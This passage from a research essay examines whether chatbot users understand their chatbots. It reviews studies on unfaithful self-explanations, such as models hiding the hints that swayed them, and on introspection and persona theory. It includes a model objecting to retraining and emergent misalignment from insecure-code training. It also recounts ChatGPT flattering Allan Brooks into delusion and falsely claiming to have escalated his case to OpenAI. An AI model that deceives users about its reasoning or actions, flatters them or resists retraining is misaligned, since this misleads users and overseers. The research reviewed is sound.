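The most important evidence against the hypothesis is a preregistered experiment from April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The conversation reduced their fear of the chatbot and increased their enjoyment of it, but also gave them a more critical and realistic understanding of its abilities.

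The people who came to like the chatbot more were also harder to impress, which does not fit well with the claim that warm feelings lead people to misjudge chatbots. If liking a program always made people overrate it, they should have come to think more highly of its abilities. Tomas could likewise have grown fonder of his chatbot while knowing its faults well.

The experiment is a limited guide to long-term users. It compared having a conversation with having none, not a warm chatbot with a cold one. People who had only read about ChatGPT may have had very high expectations that almost any contact would have lowered. GPT-3.5 also made many mistakes that an ordinary person could spot, and better chatbots give users fewer such reasons to lower their expectations. Far fewer people are now new to chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use them, including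 about a quarter who use them daily. Someone can also be realistic about what a chatbot can do but be quite wrong about how it works.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment also found that using a chatbot can make people's views of the technology more realistic. Participants answered eight factual questions with the help of written answers from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. Among participants who had seen the companion video, those who rated the cognitive capacities of language models after this task gave an average of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them before it. Ratings of emotional capacities did not fall significantly. A chatbot's contradictions are a good reason to doubt its reasoning, but they are little evidence of whether it has feelings.

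These findings don't necessarily conflict with Kirk and colleagues' trial. Using a chatbot may correct people's ideas about its abilities, while a friendly manner may make it seem more human. After a month with a warm chatbot, a user might know that it gets dates wrong but be more convinced that it has some kind of inner life than someone who had used a cold one.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people who use chatbots more see them differently. Futurism's *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality* describes a study co-written by the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming, in which most people surveyed attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more were more likely to do so. But when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries after a short chat, they found no significant link between how much people had used AI before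 and how human-like they found the chatbot. Even a firm link would not show that use changes beliefs, because people who sense a mind in a chatbot have more reason to keep talking to it. Frequent use is also a poor measure of rapport, since someone may use ChatGPT all day for spreadsheets without feeling anything for it.

### Why beliefs about minds are only a partial substitute

Few researchers have asked people how chatbots work, and there are several reasons not to rely on beliefs about consciousness as a stand-in. Those beliefs seem relevant because most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, so a user who is sure that one is conscious seems to have misunderstood it.

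People's answers about whether a chatbot is conscious depend heavily on the question. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country survey, 75% of people rated the chatbot as conscious. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and almost a quarter mentioned how well the chatbot understood their point of view. Many people may have had no opinion about the chatbot's consciousness until the researchers asked for one.

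*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports that only 11 of 123 respondents thought it completely unlikely that AI could experience consciousness. The other 112 include everyone who thought it merely improbable, and perhaps some who were thinking of future systems. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, people even attributed mental states to the word games, though presumably few of them would have said that a word game has a mind if asked directly.

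*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that the same statement about a chatbot's consciousness can express different states of mind, which researchers should not lump together. One user may mean it literally, while another means that the chatbot seems conscious during a conversation. This distinction matters in Kirk and colleagues' results, where the relationship-seeking versions had more than twice as much effect on whether AI *seems* conscious as on whether people believe it is.

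A more basic problem is that people's views on whether a chatbot is conscious may not show how well they understand its mechanism. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* mentions the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, partly because it could discuss emotions and self-awareness. He presumably knew far more about how such programs work than most people who thought he was wrong. The attached users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed denied that their chatbots were sentient, but we can't infer from this whether they could have explained how a chatbot produced even one reply.

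*Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that attributing beliefs and goals to a chatbot may help people predict it, and people can do this without believing that the goals are real. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found users consistently ascribe beliefs and intentions to systems they acknowledge have none. If such a user predicted a chatbot's replies well, it would be odd to say they had failed to understand its behaviour.

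Researchers have also focused on people's beliefs about chatbots' feelings, but to judge a chatbot's advice, people mostly need to know about its reasoning. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish attributions of experience (such as emotions and consciousness) from attributions of intelligence (such as reasoning and planning). Most of the effects of warmth described above are on ratings of experience or of a human-like manner. Warmth had no significant effect on perceived intelligence in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, and neither did the week of friendly chatting in Singapore. The main exceptions are the companion video, which raised ratings for reasoning and remembering, and the false impression of memory in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

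None of the questionnaires in these studies would have detected Tomas's belief about how his chatbot weighed the job offer. He could hold that belief and still answer every question about the chatbot's feelings as an expert would.

Researchers could detect such beliefs by adding questions to the final survey of a trial like Kirk and colleagues' that ask users to rate their understanding of the chatbot and predict its behavior. If users of the friendly versions rated their understanding higher than users of the cold ones did but predicted no better, that would be direct evidence for the first two claims in the chain.

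## Can a chatbot tell people how it reached its answer?

To find out why a friend gave them some advice, people usually ask the friend. Tomas did the same with his chatbot, and its reply was the only evidence he had about how it weighed the job offer. If such replies were reliable, users who often ask "Why?" would gradually learn how their chatbot works, and their growing confidence would be justified.

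### Why an explanation may not match the process

When Tomas asked why, the network continued a text that ended with his question. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a language model has no record of the calculations behind its answer to draw on. He calls such an explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

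This is a good argument against the idea that a chatbot looks up its reasons in some kind of log, but it doesn't prove that the explanation must be wrong. When the network writes new text, it also uses internal activity left over from processing the earlier text. Information about how an answer arose could therefore in principle affect the explanation, but only experiments can show whether it does.

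*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately represent the model's reasoning, from plausible ones, which only have to convince people. The explanation Tomas got was plausible, but it was faithful only if his Sunday visits led to the advice. If his gloomy wording led to the advice instead, the explanation was unfaithful, even though its details about his father were true.

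An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Sarkar points out that people rarely explain their behaviour by describing what their neurons did, and that a stated reason can help a user judge an answer. Tomas can consider whether seeing his father on Sundays is worth more than the salary, regardless of how the chatbot came up with that reason. But he would be wrong to treat the reason as evidence of what happened inside the program.

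### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest known example of an unfaithful explanation involves a simple sum. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a way to trace some of the steps between a model's input and its output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what they found when they used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it added 36 and 59.

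The model worked on the sum in two ways at once. One set of internal steps estimated the total, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get roughly 92. Another set worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn to add this way at school, but the steps the researchers had traced included no carrying. The explanation was right that the 6 and the 9 mattered, but most of the rest was wrong.

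Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. If that is right, a chatbot could do a task very well and still describe its method wrongly, because it learned the two skills separately.

Someone who believed the explanation could still predict Claude's answers to other sums, since both methods give the same results. They would have behavioural understanding but a false idea of the mechanism, so they would do worse at predicting mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but as far as anyone can tell, Claude doesn't use a carrying step.

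The researchers also found that the same model's written working could match its internal steps, as it did when a problem required the square root of 0.64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, although the researchers found no trace of one. If the question included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted number.

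These are a few examples from one model, and the method reveals only a fraction of what the network does. Researchers need hours to make sense of the result, even for an input of a few dozen words. Nobody could currently use the method to fully explain to Tomas why his chatbot advised him to stay.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Most researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the question. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used a multiple-choice question about which ancient culture built temple mounds. A model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When they added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was the Hohokam culture, the model switched to that answer. The professor's opinion was the only change to the question, so it probably caused the switch.

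The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the professor's influence. In one response, the model wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it claimed only that the Hohokam were associated with the temple mounds, so a reader could not have known that the professor's choice had influenced the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option for new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

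Those models came before developers began training models to write out long chains of reasoning. Chua and Evans tested three of these newer models, made by Qwen, Google and DeepSeek, and compared them with ordinary models. The table shows how often the reasoning text described a hint's influence when the hint had changed the answer.

| Hint | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
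| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| An answer planted in the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user doubts the answer and asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The newer models did much better, but they still left out most types of hint more often than they mentioned them. They did worst when the user asked "Are you sure?", the hint most like ordinary conversation. When this question made a model change its answer, its reasoning almost never gave the user's doubt as the cause.

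These percentages are rough. Models sometimes switch answers for no apparent reason, so in a few of the cases where a model didn't mention the hint, the hint may have had no effect. Chua and Evans also counted a mention only if the text made clear that the hint had changed the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites similar 2025 research by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then tested the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. These models acknowledged the hints they used between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's size mattered less than its family and how its developers had trained it.

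The best rate is encouraging, but it depends on the scoring method. When Young scored the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, among the lowest rates for any type of hint. Such hints are common in conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, so users may be least likely to be told about their own influence on its answers.

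Young also searched the responses for words referring to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the answer is shorter and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, people who read only the answer, as many chatbot users do, will usually see no mention of the hint.

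All these tests use exam questions with artificial hints. They can show that a model left out something that mattered, but can't establish that the rest of its explanation is true. They also provide little evidence about choices that involve many considerations, such as whether to move to another city.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested something closer to that situation. They had models choose between two options that differed in several ways, then asked which feature had mattered most. They compared each reply with the feature that best explained the choice, judging by the model's earlier decisions. The models chose consistently enough that new choices could be predicted well, but the features they named only partly matched the inferred ones. Tomas's chatbot made the same kind of claim when it told him that the Sunday visits had mattered most,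 and such claims were often wrong in this study.

General questions about a chatbot's character may not work any better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 models' answers to a questionnaire about their habits, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, with people's ratings of samples of the models' writing. The average correlation was 0.09, close to zero. It was somewhat higher, at 0.40, for how long-winded the models were.

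### Can explanations still help people predict a model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests with planted hints check only for failures. It proposes that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model's explanation is that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

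They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five other AI models tried to predict the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first answer. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations had delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

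If a predictor gets 70% right without explanations and 80% with them, it has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, or a third. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, depending on which model wrote the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

A model's own explanation was also more useful than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge. But a model that tends to give a lot of weight to age might also mention age often in its explanations, because it learned both habits in the same training. Its explanations would then be informative even if it had no access to the process behind a particular answer.

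In roughly 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models, and up to 15% for a very small one, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, but it can't have been the whole basis for the first answer.

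The predictors in this study were AI models. Hong and Roth tested human participants, who became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations but hardly any better at predicting the model. Information in an explanation may not help people much if they can't pick it out.

Asking again may also produce a different explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and argues that one response is not definitive evidence of faithfulness. Tomas saw only one explanation. A second might have stressed how worn out he was after his last move, and he couldn't have told which was closer to the truth.

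Developers may be able to train chatbots to explain their answers more faithfully. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models trained on examples struggled to describe even the factors they had correctly identified as influential. Rewarding models for faithful explanations worked better, and the correlation between what drove their decisions and what they wrote about those decisions reached 0.66.

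### Do models know anything about their own processing?

If a model has no access to its own processing, its explanations can only be accurate by luck or because it has learned facts about itself from text. For example, developers may train a chatbot to write, correctly, that it is a language model. To find out whether a model has such access, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the model's reports change with it.

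In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity of one of Anthropic's Claude models while it processed text in capital letters. He subtracted its activity on a comparison text, which left a pattern that represented capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's internal activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It gave this reply before the pattern had visibly affected its writing, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

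When Lindsey injected a concept at the most suitable strength and place in the network, the two best models detected and named it about 20% of the time. He calls the ability "highly unreliable". He also warns that models add details that may be invented, such as a claim that the thought stood out unnaturally. A user who received such a reply could not tell which parts were true.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this result shows awareness of internal states. A model might detect that something is odd without being able to tell where the oddness comes from. To test this, they added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without tampering with the network. Four open models frequently reported tampering in these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models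 Lindsey used. Those models might not have made this mistake, but Lindsey's experiment could not have detected it if they had.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when researchers simply asked a model whether a concept had been injected, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a model could have access to its earlier internal states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but stayed below 1% without one. The network apparently had information about the injection that the plain question did not bring out. Someone who casually asks a chatbot "Why?" may get a less accurate answer than the network could have produced.

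Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied how a model can come to report accurately on its decisions. They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with different preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and less about its price. The model saw only which choices were correct, not the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how much weight each feature had. They had set the preferences at random, so the model couldn't do well by giving reasons that most people would find sensible.

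| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| How well the choices matched the characters' preferences (correlation) | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| How well the model's reports matched its own choices (correlation) | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. A user who judged the early version's explanations by the quality of its decisions would have trusted those explanations far too much.

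The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model reported accurately and the other did not. In the accurate models, the parts of the network that influenced the choices overlapped more with the parts that influenced the reports (a similarity of 0.34, against 0.08). This suggests that the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices. The finding is good evidence against the claim in Sarkar's title that language models *cannot* explain themselves. But the task was very narrow, and the researchers had to look inside the networks to find this difference.

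*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on whether models can access their own inner states mixed. It cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. So a chatbot's account of how it reached its answer sometimes contains real information about the process, but people can't tell whether it does from how fluent it is.

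### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even a useful chain of reasoning can mislead people if they misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 native English speakers, nearly all with at least a bachelor's degree. The participants read texts that two reasoning models had written while solving simple school maths problems.

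The researchers first worked out which sentences in a text had influenced later ones. They deleted only one sentence and let the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Participants then saw the later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose which of the four would change it if removed. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

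On average, participants got 29% of the 50 questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People did no better if they took longer over a question, used AI more often or expected to do well. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

One problem asked how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model later wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". The earlier sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though most people would probably look for the one that mentioned the 60 metres. Without that remark, the model began to plan its calculation and did not restate the length of a sprint.

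This example also shows why the result is less damning than it sounds. The length of a sprint was in the original problem too, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted one mention. A sentence can therefore contain information essential to the solution and still count as having no influence in this test. Participants may have understood the maths and failed only to guess which remark led to which sentence. Levy and colleagues also did not compare the model's notes with notes written by people, which might have been just as hard to judge.

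Still, readers did poorly at their assigned task. They scored 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on texts by Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. Reading Qwen-3's texts as a human train of thought seems to have led people away from the right answer.

### Allan Brooks and the report that never existed

Users also ask chatbots whether their answers are true and what happens to their conversations. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases.

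The best-documented example from a long, intense exchange is Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that he had used ChatGPT for years and thought of it as an improved search engine. In May 2025 he began talking to it about mathematics. Five days into the exchange he named it Lawrence, and it became something of a companion and lab partner.

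Over about three weeks and 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Futurism reports that he asked for an honest opinion more than 50 times, and that when he asked whether he sounded crazy, ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy". He eventually stopped believing this with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

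When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. It then wrote that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Futurism reports that when he asked for proof, it replied that the conversation had automatically set off a critical alert inside the company's systems. It repeatedly claimed to have submitted reports and marked the conversation for human review, but it had no ability to do any of this.

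Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that the experience was "the most traumatic thing in my life". According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), he is now suing OpenAI. OpenAI told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

The case shows that a chatbot can give a detailed and entirely false account of its own functions, and repeat it when a user asks for evidence. OpenAI could confirm, without looking inside the network, that no such function existed. But the false account was about what the program could do, so we can't learn from it how ChatGPT produced its praise of his mathematics.

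The Brooks case is also weak evidence that closeness makes people believe such accounts. Brooks seems to have been very attached to "Lawrence" earlier, but the chatbot made its claims about reporting after he had realised that it had misled him, and he was sceptical enough to ask for proof. He also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself rather than rely on the chatbot's promise alone. And journalists report cases like his because they are extreme, so these cases can't show how often ordinary users believe false accounts of how their chatbots work.

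Steven Adler nearly believed this account, although he had no relationship with "Lawrence". He had worked at OpenAI for four years, some of them as a safety researcher, and read the whole conversation afterwards. He told Nolan he knew ChatGPT didn't have this ability, but it was so convincing and adamant that he wondered whether it had since gained it. He contacted OpenAI, which told him it had not. Brooks had also written to the company, but according to Adler the replies were largely generic, and some offered advice on changing his personalisation settings.

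## Can long acquaintance with a chatbot bring real understanding?

A dog owner can often tell when her dog wants to go out, although she knows nothing about its brain and it can't explain itself. A regular user might get to know a chatbot in the same way, by watching what it does, even if its explanations of its own answers are unreliable. It would then be unfair to call the user's sense of understanding an illusion. This defence of users like Tomas holds only if predicting a system is a way of understanding it, reasoning about a chatbot's character predicts what it writes, and frequent users learn that character from the many replies they see.

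### Predicting without knowing the mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the first idea. Someone playing against a chess computer would predict its next move far better by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move than by studying its circuits or program. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and aims and expecting it to act sensibly on them. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts counts as having beliefs, so a person who uses it need not be pretending or confused.

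This seems right, and it is why behavioural understanding counts as understanding. Tomas could even use it to find out whether the Sunday visits affected his advice, however the network processed them.

But the stance is useful only if it predicts well, and chess is an easy case. Everyone knows what a chess computer is aiming at, and a strong player can work out what a good move would be. Advice about a job has no single best answer, so Tomas would have to know what this particular chatbot tends to favour. The stance also fails when a system malfunctions. Dennett thought people then have to consider how the system is built, which most chatbot users can't do.

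### Predicting a character

Chatbots may suit the intentional stance unusually well because of how developers train them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note that a network trained to predict human writing has to continue speeches, quarrels and stories in character. They argue that further training picks out one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. They think users mostly deal with this character. On this view, it is reasonable to attribute wishes to the Assistant, as readers do to people in a novel, though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network. For example, someone who knows that the Assistant called Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests can predict that it will also object to being retrained to answer them.

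Some of the evidence comes from side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it, the model also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people. The code contained no such statements, but a programmer who secretly sabotages clients is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if training teaches the network what sort of character it is playing. *Story Imprinting* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on stories about contrasting characters behaved like whichever character was more similar to an AI assistant.

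If this account is right, reasoning about character is a sensible method, but it works better for judging the chatbot's manner and intentions than its accuracy. Marks and colleagues mention that models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no and then corrected itself. They compare such mistakes to those of a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so can't write a character who does. This is plausible, but it means that someone could know the character perfectly and still have no idea of the limits of the author's knowledge. It also makes the account hard to test, since human-like behaviour supports it and much other behaviour can be attributed to those limits.

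Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character explains. They describe a possible case in which a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and the network learns to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention. None of these characters would aim to keep the user talking, so a user who considered only his friendly companion's motives would miss that aim. They also expect that much more training after the first stage could make chatbots less like characters, although they had not noticed this happening during 2025.

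Other writers also have doubts about the idea. *llms roleplay characters*, which accepts the general picture, complains that companies other than Anthropic put "essentially no effort" into making the Assistant a coherent character. If so, users of some chatbots have less of a character to get to know. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a model like Claude would not develop human values if it became superintelligent, but this could be true even if reasoning about its character predicts its behavior well today.

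### How well do people predict successes and failures?

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

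People revised their estimates in fairly regular ways, but the models did not always perform as people expected. In one case, a model worked out where a footballer would be playing after several players swapped positions. This made people more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

To measure the fit between expectations and answers, the researchers gave each prediction a score:

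score = *y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the person's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the answer will be correct, and *y* is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. People get credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones. The number *α* sets how much the doubt counts. A value of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure.

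On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best average of eight models for the less cautious user (0.569) but the worst for the very cautious user (0.379). The best model for the very cautious user scored 0.392, though it was much smaller and weaker than GPT-4. A more capable model can therefore serve people worse if its successes lead them to trust it with the wrong questions. For example, someone who sees a model do advanced calculus may assume it can do simpler calculus.

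The differences for cautious users were tiny, though. The scores also used a statistical model's predictions of what people would believe after seeing only one answer, so they are weak evidence about someone who has seen thousands. The language models tested are several generations old.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They used 414 school maths problems, of which ChatGPT solved 82% and people 67%. ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it wrong. Participants made some allowance for the difference between humans and AI, but not enough. They still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was only about half as strong as when they predicted another person's success.

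The same assumption can make people too suspicious. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot. One group saw answers with misunderstandings that a sensible person might have had, and the other saw equally useless answers with stranger misunderstandings. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, and its strange mistakes did not mean it was worse overall.

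Current models would solve nearly all of those maths problems, but how hard people find a task can still be a poor guide to how well a model will do it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set models visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Human difficulty is a good guide in other areas. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts had judged the prediction easier. So *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) probably goes too far in arguing that our intuitions about how AI generalises between tasks are "dramatically off the mark". Those intuitions seem right for some tasks and badly wrong for others, and an ordinary user has no easy way to tell which.

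### Predicting what a chatbot would choose

Tomas asked for advice on a personal decision with no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment closer to his situation. In it, 300 Americans made a series of choices about money, then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants were not told this.

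| Choice | People's own average | Their prediction for the chatbot | The chatbot's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How often to cooperate with a stranger when betrayal pays better | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems that people had first faced themselves, their average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what it chose. Individuals also expected the chatbot to share their tastes. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average typically predicted that GPT-4o would give three or four more. These results are direct evidence that people project onto a chatbot, which the experiments with judges and radiologists could not provide.

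People who used generative AI at least two days a week were no better than others at predicting GPT-4o's choices, and neither were those who paid for it. But two days a week is hardly close acquaintance. GPT-4o also had to choose immediately, without any conversation or written reasoning, so knowing how a chatbot usually talks may not help much in predicting its choices. About 11% of participants copied text from the study's web pages, perhaps to put the questions to a chatbot. Their errors were roughly 15% smaller, so trying the questions out may have worked better than relying on experience.

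People seem to be better at predicting a chatbot's manner. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how empathetic it would be. Their predictions matched measurements of the network's internal activity quite well (a correlation of 0.68), so they could tell which instructions would produce a kinder chatbot, but they greatly overestimated the strength of some traits.

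### What practice teaches

Frequent users have seen more replies than novices, and this teaches them something. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, even one short conversation gave people a more realistic view of a chatbot's abilities. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research by Rapp and colleagues in which heavy users and people with a computing background treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices were more likely to see such a reply as the model acting on its own, and found it uncanny. Long experience apparently made the chatbot seem more like a machine to these heavy users.

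The clearest evidence that practice improves predictions comes from machine translation. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people 16 short passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. For each passage, participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, and a separate program used the resulting text to answer a question. They earned points if the program's answer was right, but fewer the more sentences they sent. To do well, they had to pick out only the mistakes that could make the answer wrong.

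People who spoke French fluently or moderately well got better at this over the 16 passages. Those with only basic French did not, and began sending more sentences than they needed to. The groups were small, at 13 to 18 people each, but the result makes sense because people learn about a system's mistakes from experience if they know enough to notice them. Even the people who improved mostly relied on visible signs such as incomplete sentences, which a fluent chatbot rarely produces.

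Dreyfuss and Raux also gave people practice, and varied how human the AI seemed. Participants decided 60 times whether to hand a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems.

When the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box", 73% of participants ended up choosing this policy. When they gave it a name and made its answers appear as if typed by a person, only 55% did, and 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% for the black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the two versions of the AI did not differ in warmth. Still, if people learn less from the same experience when an AI seems human, Tomas may learn less from months with a friendly chatbot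 than from months with a dull one.

He also gets much less feedback than these participants did. If a recipe fails, he finds out at dinner, but he will never learn how the other job would have turned out. He usually asks each question once, so he doesn't see how different wording would have changed the answer. He may have read thousands of replies without testing many predictions.

Sycophancy probably makes this worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people worked on programming problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Their confidence matched the accuracy of their beliefs about the problem better after using the less sycophantic chatbot than before, but they showed no such improvement after using the other. The study measured confidence about the problem, not about the chatbot, but users have few chances to discover any kind of mistake when a chatbot rarely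 contradicts them.

### Claims to know a model from very long conversations

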